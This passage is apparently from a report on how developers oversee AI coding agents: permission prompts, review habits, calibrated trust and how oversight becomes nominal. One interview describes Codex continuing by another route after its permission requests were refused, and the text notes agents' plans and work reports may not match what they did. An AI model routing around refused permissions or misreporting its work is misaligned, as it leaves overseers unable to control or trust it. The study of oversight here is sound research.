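The survey sample is also far from representative of programmers. Wu and colleagues recruited 124 of the respondents through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States. The team discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished too quickly. Everyone in the sample was still using agents, and developers who had tried them and given up might have reported less autonomy.

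### What makes developers step in

Most respondents (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what the developer had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Developers therefore seem to intervene mostly to protect their plan. But risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, so the percentages don't show which problem developers care about more.

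Developers are less attentive to individual actions. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands, and found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that was not significant. Wu and colleagues treat this as a habit but not necessarily a mistake, since quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar or harmless action.

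A permission prompt formally lets the user decide whether an action runs, but if she approves without looking, the agent has in effect decided. Records of manual approval can therefore understate how many of these decisions people have handed over. The developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they were not compensating by reviewing prompts more carefully.

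### Execution under a person's plan

The coding evidence supports the claim that people delegate execution. Anthropic's data comes from transcripts and Wu and colleagues' from self-reports. These sources have different weaknesses, so their agreement strengthens the claim somewhat. The evidence that people delegate planning is much weaker. Agents make some planning decisions, and in some sessions nearly all of them, but neither study shows that the agents' share is growing.

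We also can't tell from these figures whether people keep the planning because agents would do it badly. Feng and colleagues propose a test that could help. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involved. If too few succeed, a user approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and becomes more involved until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. This shows the least human involvement the agent needs to do the work. If people were much more involved than that in ordinary use, they would be keeping some decisions by choice.

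Developers might have good reasons to keep making some decisions themselves, even with a very capable agent. An agent may be able to build a flawless checkout page, but whether customers should be able to buy without opening an account depends on what the shop's owner wants. Some developers also want to do the thinking themselves. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

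The evidence from coding therefore applies more strongly to execution than to planning in other knowledge work. A lawyer who follows the programmers' example would tell an agent which clauses to look for and let it search a thousand contracts, but she would still decide which terms her client should accept. Similarly, the coding record is better evidence that AI researchers will let agents run experiments than that they will let agents choose which ones to run.

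## Calibrated trust in coding agents

A developer who has stopped reading her agent's code may be careless, or she may have good reason to think reading it is no longer worth her time. Her approval record would look the same either way. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what well-placed trust is and how much checking is enough.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from research on older automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is her behavior, which also depends on factors such as her workload and her confidence in her own skill. Auto-approval and quick reviews are forms of reliance, and a developer with a deadline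 may rely heavily on an agent she hardly trusts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites Baltes and colleagues, who caution against measuring trust by whether people accept an agent's work.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". Parasuraman and Riley named the matching behaviours in a 1997 paper, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

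High trust can be calibrated if the agent is good enough to justify it. People who trust automation more don't always pay less attention to it. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See describe, people with a complacent attitude to automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while less complacent people caught 18.7%.

Habit is harder to distinguish from calibration, because a developer who approves everything out of habit may happen to have an excellent agent. But if an update made the agent worse at something, only a calibrated user would start checking that kind of work. Lee and See say that trust has "temporal specificity" when it follows such changes, and "functional specificity" when it distinguishes between the different things a system does. A developer whose trust is functionally specific might let her agent arrange a web page unsupervised but watch closely when it changes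 a database.

### When checking pays

Suppose the agent has finished a code change and the developer has to decide whether to review it. Let p be the chance that the change contains an error, d the share of errors that her review would catch, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of the review. If she skips the review, her expected loss is p × L. If she does the review, she pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average from the errors she misses. The review is therefore worth doing when

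p × d × L > c

Take some illustrative numbers. The review costs $20 of her time and catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $500. If 10% of such changes contain an error, the review saves 0.10 × 0.6 × $500 = $30 on average, which is more than the $20 it costs. If only 4% do, it saves $12 and she should skip it. The threshold is

p = c / (d × L) = 20 / (0.6 × 500) ≈ 6.7%

So checking less can be the correct response to a better agent. If her agent's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, for example, she is right to stop reviewing these changes.

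The answer also depends on what an error would cost. In a payment system, where an uncaught error might cost $5,000, the same review saves $120 on average even at an error rate of 4%.

A review can also cost more than it saves because the developer would catch too few errors. If the change is in a programming language she barely knows, she might catch only 10% of them. At an error rate of 10%, her review would then save $5 and cost $20. But the unreviewed change still carries an expected loss of $50, so the agent isn't trustworthy just because her review isn't worthwhile. She might do better to ask a colleague who knows the language, or to write the change herself in one she knows. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 13 of 21 engineers worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which amounts to worrying that d is low.

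The rule leaves out some benefits of reviewing. Reading the code helps a developer keep understanding her own project, and 12 of Shukla's 21 respondents feared losing that understanding. Reviewing is also one of the main ways to estimate p. If she reviews nothing, she learns only about the errors that later cause visible problems, so her estimate of p may be far too low. She should therefore review some changes even when no single review is worth it under the rule.

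### Accurate on average

A developer can know exactly how often her agent fails and still misjudge which changes to review. Suppose it makes 90 routine changes, 2% of which contain an error, and 10 database changes, 22% of which do. The average error rate is 4%, and if she applies the rule to that average, she will review nothing. Her options compare as follows, with the same costs as before.

| What she reviews | Cost of reviewing | Expected loss from errors | Total |
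|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Everything | $2,000 | $800 | $2,800 |
| Only the database changes | $200 | $1,340 | $1,540 |

Reviewing nothing is better than reviewing everything, but she could save another $460 by checking only the ten changes on which the agent is unreliable. If she compared only the first two options, she might wrongly conclude that her trust is about right. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) similarly points out that a single benchmark score doesn't show the conditions under which an agent tends to fail, and suggests that developers look instead at how the agent does on tasks about as complex as their own.

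To show that developers' trust in agents is calibrated, we would need evidence that they check more where errors are more likely or more harmful. A fall in how much they check overall can't show this, whether or not the agents have improved.

### Interruptions and interventions

The best-known evidence that experienced users still pay attention comes from Anthropic's study of February 2026. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%, although they also auto-approved more. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to stop the agent because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and although the rate nearly doubles, the difference is only about four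 turns in a hundred.

Interruptions are good evidence that experienced users don't simply start the agent and walk away, because a user has to be present to interrupt it. But the increase in interruptions would probably occur even if users became no more attentive. In Manual mode, a user can stop a bad command by refusing permission. Once she turns on auto-approval, she has to interrupt the agent to stop the same command, so her objection is counted as an interruption instead of a refusal.

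Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. A user might notice one in four of the turns in which her agent goes wrong, and interrupt only those. On easy work, where the agent goes wrong in 20% of turns, she would interrupt 5% of turns and miss mistakes in 15%. If she moved to harder work, where it goes wrong in 36% of turns, and stayed equally attentive, she would interrupt 9% and miss mistakes in 27%. The interruption rate can therefore rise even as users miss more errors.

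Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Users probably raise most of their objections after the agent stops. The Stanford paper *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users, but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Many users are clearly looking at the results, or at least running them. But the pushback rate doesn't measure how many errors they missed, and these users chose to publish their sessions, so they may be unusually engaged.

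The figures from Anthropic's staff seem to be stronger evidence, because they include a measure of results. Interventions per session fell by 39% while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and people should intervene less when agents succeed more often.

It is hard to say whether people cut back their interventions by the right amount. If the success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the failure rate fell only from 90% to 80%, and a 39% cut in interventions would look hasty. If it doubled from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two-thirds, and the same cut would look cautious. The two measures also seem to cover different work. The success rate is for the hardest tasks, while the interventions are an average per session, so people might have stopped intervening mainly in easy sessions.

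Claude judged success from records of the sessions, so a session in which the agent introduced a bug that nobody noticed could easily count as a success. This is a serious weakness here, because we would expect more unnoticed bugs if people were checking too little.

### Questions from the agent

People could also reasonably watch an agent less if it stopped to ask whenever it was unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asks more often than users interrupt it.

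This is evidence about Claude's calibration, and it bears on the user's only indirectly. If the agent asks at the right moments, then the absence of a question is a reason to check less. Suppose that 10% of tasks would go wrong without help, and that the agent stops to ask on half of those and on a tenth of the rest. Among the tasks on which it asks nothing, the share that go wrong is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.81) ≈ 5.8%

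This is below the 6.7% threshold from the earlier example, so a developer who had been reviewing every change could skip those the agent asked no questions about. But if the agent asks about only a fifth of the tasks that would go wrong, the error rate among the tasks it doesn't ask about is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.81), or about 9%, and she should keep reviewing those too.

Nobody knows how often Claude's questions come at the right time in real use. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it acts, may affect the figures. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get a password or some other form of access in 12%. Stopping to ask for access doesn't show that an agent can tell whether its code is right.

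*SWE-chat*, meanwhile, reports that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. The two findings are compatible, because clarification requests can double and still be rare. But if agents seldom ask, their silence gives developers little reason to assume that all is well.

### Human involvement on complex work

One of Anthropic's findings seems to be direct evidence against calibration. Anthropic examined individual tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file) made through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Humans were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. If agents fail more often on complex work, people appear to be less involved where they should be more involved.

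Anthropic suggests two explanations. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom. Under the checking rule, the first explanation means that c rises with complexity, which could justify checking each step less, but only if p and L don't rise faster.

Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The true gap between them could be wider or narrower. However, Anthropic can't see whether a person later reviews the work in another system. Counting by tool call also makes long jobs look less supervised than they are. If a person approves a plan, the agent takes 200 steps, and the person then spends an hour reading the result, nearly all of those steps may count as having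 no human involved.

In the same data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But a reversible mistake can still do damage before anyone reverses it, as when a faulty login page lets strangers in for a week.

### Supervision before and after the run

Researchers have to ask or watch people to find out where they do their checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, mostly experienced programmers, in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four kinds of oversight.

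Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete or keeping a file of instructions about the project. They planned the work with the agent, questioned its proposals, and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They sometimes monitored the agent while it ran. Afterward they reviewed its output, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most.

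The developers rarely monitored the agent while it ran, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. If an agent will finish in a few minutes and the plan is already settled, there is little to gain from watching. One developer also found that an agent that had gone off track didn't recover when redirected, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

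These developers could have switched on auto-approval, never interrupted the agent, and still supervised it a good deal. Approval counts would not include the hour they spent on a plan or the hour they spent reading the code. The interviews show that developers can shift their checking to these stages, but not how common this is, because only 17 people took part, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

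People may also review agents' work differently from how they say they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people decide on agents' permission requests, cites eye-tracking research that found such a gap. The interviewees also described shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, accepting passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked wrong.

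Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. The checking rule partly supports this view. Suppose that a quick look costs $2 and catches 15% of errors, while a full review still costs $20 and catches 60%. At an error rate of 4%, the quick look saves $3, a net gain of $1, whereas the full review has a net loss of $8. At 10%, the quick look has a net gain of $5.50 and the full review $10. A quick look is the better choice for reliable work, and a calibrated developer would switch to a full review as the risk of error increased.

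The shortcuts also miss certain kinds of errors, which an average catch rate doesn't reveal. A plan doesn't show where the agent departed from it. If the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

### Whether checking follows risk

Some interviewees did adjust their checking sensibly, according to how serious an error would be. One read and approved every line when working on part of a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

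The results of the survey by Wu and colleagues are more mixed. Developers were less likely to allow the more sensitive actions without close review. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files this way, compared with 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Half required an extra human review for high-risk changes.

In the survey, 65 respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. Perhaps their employers had other protections, such as keeping agents away from the live system, that made each approval less important. Without such protections, these developers were checking less where errors could do more harm.

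Users in *SWE-chat* likewise kept more of the agent's code in sessions where it was riskier. When the agent wrote virtually all the code that a session contributed to the project, users kept 65.0% of the lines it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. But an automated scanner found that code from the first kind of session introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. The researchers say the higher acceptance may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny. People may also let agents write everything mainly in projects where a security hole matters little.

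In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, the clearest departure from calibration was that developers tended to trust the agent more on subjects they didn't know. One said he usually has to trust the model about software libraries he has never used. Another gave the same request to two agents and had more confidence when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake. A third had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but he also said he couldn't judge Go code.

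## Oversight in name only

Nominal oversight is human approval or review that would seldom catch an error. A developer who opens each pull request, scrolls to the bottom and approves it provides nominal oversight. So does a colleague who reads every line in a programming language he barely knows. However hard a reviewer tries, the oversight is nominal if the review would seldom catch an error.

Oversight in name only is worse in one way than having no check at all. A developer who turns off permission prompts knows that nobody is looking at the commands. If she instead clicks through the prompts without reading them, she leaves a record of human approval that she and her colleagues may rely on.

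### How checking becomes nominal

The idea is much older than coding agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which added that reliable automation can make people complacent, so that they monitor it less. People who supervise highly automated systems can also fall "out of the loop" and no longer understand what the system is doing well enough to intervene.

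People who oversee coding agents can lose the attention, skill and time they need to check the work. Each time a reviewer finds nothing wrong, she has more reason to think she could have skipped the check. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their main experiment. One said he had examined the system's work at first, then stopped once he knew it was doing a good job. Another felt her coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything. The more an agent produces, the less time reviewers have to check each piece.

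A reviewer gets little warning when her checking gets worse. Suppose she reviews ten changes a day, 2% of them contain an error, and she catches 60% of those errors. She then finds an error about every eight working days. If her attention slips and she catches only 30%, she finds one about every 17. But she would see the same change if she had stayed as careful as ever and the agent's error rate had halved, so she can't tell from the errors she finds whether she has become worse or the agent has become better.

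To find out, someone has to know where the errors are. Researchers can arrange this by planting them.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each task came with a brief listing what the code had to do. The agent wrote its solution straight into the file, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could submit it. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

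The researchers decided in advance what kind of code the agent would first produce. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal. One of these tasks asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could discover this by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero.

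Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). In the other 43 they handed in faulty code, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was barely lower when they missed the defect (4.12) than when they fixed it (4.30).

A catch rate of 39% is too high to count as nominal oversight, but it averages very different kinds of checking. In 40 of the 71 tasks, participants examined a risk specific to the requirements, and they fixed the defect in 26 of those (65%). In the other 31, they mostly relied on the automatic checks or did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They fixed the defect in only two of those (6%).

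Generic checking was therefore nominal oversight, even though it kept people busy. The participant went beyond the compulsory checks in all but six of the 71 tasks. People told to test specific requirements might not catch 65% of defects, since those who thought of doing so themselves may have been the better programmers. A good test was not always enough either, as in five tasks the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

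Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. So careful checking may look like inactivity in a usage log, and someone who sends the agent many follow-up messages may be doing hardly any checking.

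Skill in Python predicted who caught the defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. In the Claude Code records, people who have run more sessions approve less by hand. If using agents taught people where agents go wrong, experienced users would have good reason to check more selectively. The experiment gives no sign of such learning, although with 36 people it could easily have missed a modest effect.

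After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, including what they had missed, and the catch rate rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Participants made extra checks about as often as before (in roughly 91% of tasks both times), but they recognised the defect more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and some from suspicion, as one participant said that an unexpected failure made him think there might be a trap. Developers at work get no such report on silent defects unless the defects later cause trouble.

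Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert but that a single success may undo this.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the numbers very well. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, participants fixed it about 39% of the time. If the failure had made people alert and the effect had then worn off, the catch rate should have returned to around 39%, but it was only 1 in 11. The 11 tasks also came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and chance could account for much of it.

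There are other reasons not to apply the 39% to professional work. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and only seven rated themselves advanced. They wrote single functions in a laboratory, and one said he had put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The overall rate also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. Professionals working on their own code might do better. But two-thirds of the tasks contained an error, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is usually right.

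### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If most requests are safe, attentive users will also have a high approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them deserve a refusal. An attentive user refuses those 30 and approves 97%. An inattentive user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad requests. If the agent improved and only five requests in 1,000 were bad, the attentive user would approve 99.5%. A rise in the approval rate could therefore mean that agents are better or that users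 are more careless.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but refuse only 3% of its permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything put in front of them, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one is an ordinary way of asking for changes. The gap fits the earlier evidence that people keep more of the planning than of the execution. It doesn't show that users pay too little attention to permission requests, because we don't know whether many more than 3% of them deserved a refusal.

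Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if repeated approvals wear down attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people rather than the same people over time.

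If users at work did as badly, their approval would tell us almost nothing. They would approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and about 97% of ordinary ones. An approval would then multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by

0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

If one command in 1,000 was dangerous before anyone looked, about 0.9 in 1,000 would be dangerous among those that a person had approved.

Users at work may well do better than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose and so had less reason to read the prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the study to support replacing those prompts with its own classifier. Still, 13.6% is very low for a command chosen to be clearly dangerous, and prompts would be a reliable safeguard only if ordinary users were far more careful than the testers.

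### What practitioners say about permission requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, about a third (33.6%) said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

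The same survey also has evidence that users calibrate their trust. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Most (82.2%) are more willing to grant permission when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. A user who follows these rules will rightly approve many requests at a glance.

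People also approve requests quickly for reasons unrelated to risk. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. The agent is no more reliable close to a deadline, so checking that depends on the deadline is poorly calibrated. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure, and that tools shouldn't treat it as proof of what the user wants.

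People may also fail to act on their good intentions about risky requests. The paper cites an experiment by Yan (2026) in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different permission systems. When an action beyond the agent's task went ahead, it was usually because a person had explicitly approved it at the time.

Users may lose control even when they refuse an agent's requests. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, then found that it had stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had tried to set. A count of his refusals would suggest attentive oversight, even though he no longer knew what Codex was doing.

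The respondents volunteered through professional contacts and social media, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The survey is more useful for showing that selective checking and fatigue both occur, often in the same people.

### More code than people can review

A developer who clicks through prompts may still intend to read the finished code, or leave that to a colleague. Whether anyone reads it depends partly on how much there is. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many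 as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
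| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. If the starting shares held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time got no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and 32% of them, or about 99, got no human review, nine times as many as before. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were doing more substantive reviewing, but it covered a much smaller share of pull requests. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

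He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined a little. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

One could reasonably conclude that the company's trust was well placed. Human review may have been more thorough than necessary, and automated reviewers now caught many of the same errors. If lighter review had let much more bad code through, developers would probably have had to undo more of it.

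But a developer can only revert an error that someone has noticed. Suppose that 5% of changes used to be faulty and that people discovered and reverted half of those, which gives a revert rate of 2.5%. If 8% are now faulty and people discover and revert only 30% of those, the revert rate is almost the same, at 2.4%, but the share of changes with an undiscovered fault has risen from 2.5% to 5.6%. A steady merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the same overloaded reviewers decide what to merge. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

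The study shows that much of the oversight moved from people to software. It is much less clear that oversight as a whole got worse, because nobody measured how many errors human comments used to catch or how many automated reviews catch now. A quick human approval combined with a good automated review might be adequate, though the human part could still be nominal.

Reviewers did not seem to check AI-written code less carefully than human-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review after the mandate, and drew about 9% more human comments. Review also thinned for human-written code, which suggests the cause was volume more than misplaced trust in AI.

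### Review in other projects

Evidence from other records is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, much as before agents existed. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

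Review was much rarer for the contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators". Their review rate was already unusual in early 2024, at about 50%, before agentic tools were in use, and it later fell below 30%. Among projects active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so part of the apparent decline came from a change in which projects were in the data.

Two studies of pull requests seem to disagree about how closely people look at AI-assisted work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little stake in the project went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests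 merged faster than human ones. But pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of more active reviewers.

Both findings could be true, since a few long discussions can raise the average number of comments while most pull requests get no review. Comment counts are also a poor measure of human attention unless they exclude comments written by software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

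Anthropic faces the same pressure. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". Taken alone, the bottleneck suggests that review at Anthropic was not yet nominal, since code would not have to wait for people who approved everything at a glance. But a bottleneck also creates pressure to review faster or to leave more of the reviewing to software.

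An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the tool adds something to human checking. But it would have missed the rest, and the test didn't measure how well it catches errors that never caused an incident.

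### Distrust without checking

Light checking of agents conflicts with the distrust many people report. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI tools and only 3% trusted it highly, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Yet 84% used the tools or planned to. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) also reports that both use and distrust are growing. About 47% used AI tools daily in 2025, and over 70% did in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, as cited by He and colleagues.

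This is compatible with calibrated trust, since a developer can be willing to use a tool every day because she checks its output. The percentages would be worrying if people who distrust the tools used them without checking their output.

*Let the Agent Do It?* comes closer to answering this with data from 2026. Of the 115 people surveyed, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed, and 73.9% said they manually review its changes. The paper reports the two answers separately, but they limit each other. Since 26.1% didn't report reviewing changes by hand, at most that many could have been doubters who don't. At least 36.5% of the whole sample must then have both doubted and reviewed:

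62.6% − 26.1% = 36.5%

So between 58% (36.5 out of 62.6) and 100% of people who doubt their agents say they review the agent's changes. Up to 42% might not, though some of those could be using another method, such as a second agent. The survey also didn't measure how good the reviews are. In the laboratory, people reported checking fairly thoroughly even when they missed the defect, with an average rating of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 4.14 when they caught it.

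### Telling calibrated trust from nominal oversight

Approval rates, merge rates and reviewers' confidence are poor ways to distinguish calibrated trust from nominal oversight, because they can be high in both cases. The experiments so far took place in artificial settings, and the records from real projects don't show how many errors there were to catch. Planting known errors in real pull requests would directly measure the share that reviewers catch, and any they missed would be removed before release. Varying the seriousness of the errors would also show whether reviewers check more when more is at stake.

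| Observation | Expected with calibrated trust | Expected with nominal oversight | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | High for serious errors | Low for all errors | Dissanayake and colleagues: 28 of 71 silent defects. Anthropic: 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Neither used people's real work |
| Catch rate after many approvals | Steady | Falling | Anthropic: about 17% early in a session, 5% after 50 or more prompts |
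| Review time against risk | Longer for riskier changes | Similar for all changes | Self-reports of closer attention to risky requests, in *Let the Agent Do It?* |
| Response when an agent gets worse | More checking of the affected work | Little change | A small, uncertain comparison after visible failures, by Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Later reverts and incidents | No more common after light review | More common after light review | He and colleagues: reverts flat across the company, incidents not measured |

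## From code to other knowledge work

Other professions will follow programmers in leaving agents alone only if they share the conditions that led programmers to do so. Anthropic left this question open in its February 2026 study. It says the move away from step-by-step approval "may be slower or take a different form" where checking an agent's output takes the same expertise as producing it.

### What makes software easy to delegate

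Programmers had automatic tests long before they had agents. These tests catch some of an agent's mistakes without anyone's help, and the agent can use the failures to correct itself. Programmers also have version control, which lets a team restore any saved version of a project if the current one is broken. Their work is already text, which is what language models read and write. Because they can program, they can build whatever the agent lacks, such as a new test or a connection to the company's database.

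Other fields have some of these advantages and lack others.

| Field | Automatic checks | Undoing mistakes | Work already in text or data | Users who build their own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Some: the code runs, the totals match | Easy if the original data is kept | Yes | Many |
| Finance | Some: the accounts balance | Easy for an entry, hard for a payment | Mostly | Many, in spreadsheets |
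| Marketing | Response rates, after publication | Easy for a draft, hard once people have seen it | Mostly | Some |
| Law | Few: missing clauses, undefined terms | Easy for a draft, hard after signing | Mostly | Few |
| Medicine | Few: dose limits, drug interactions | Easy for a record, often impossible for a treatment | Partly | Few |

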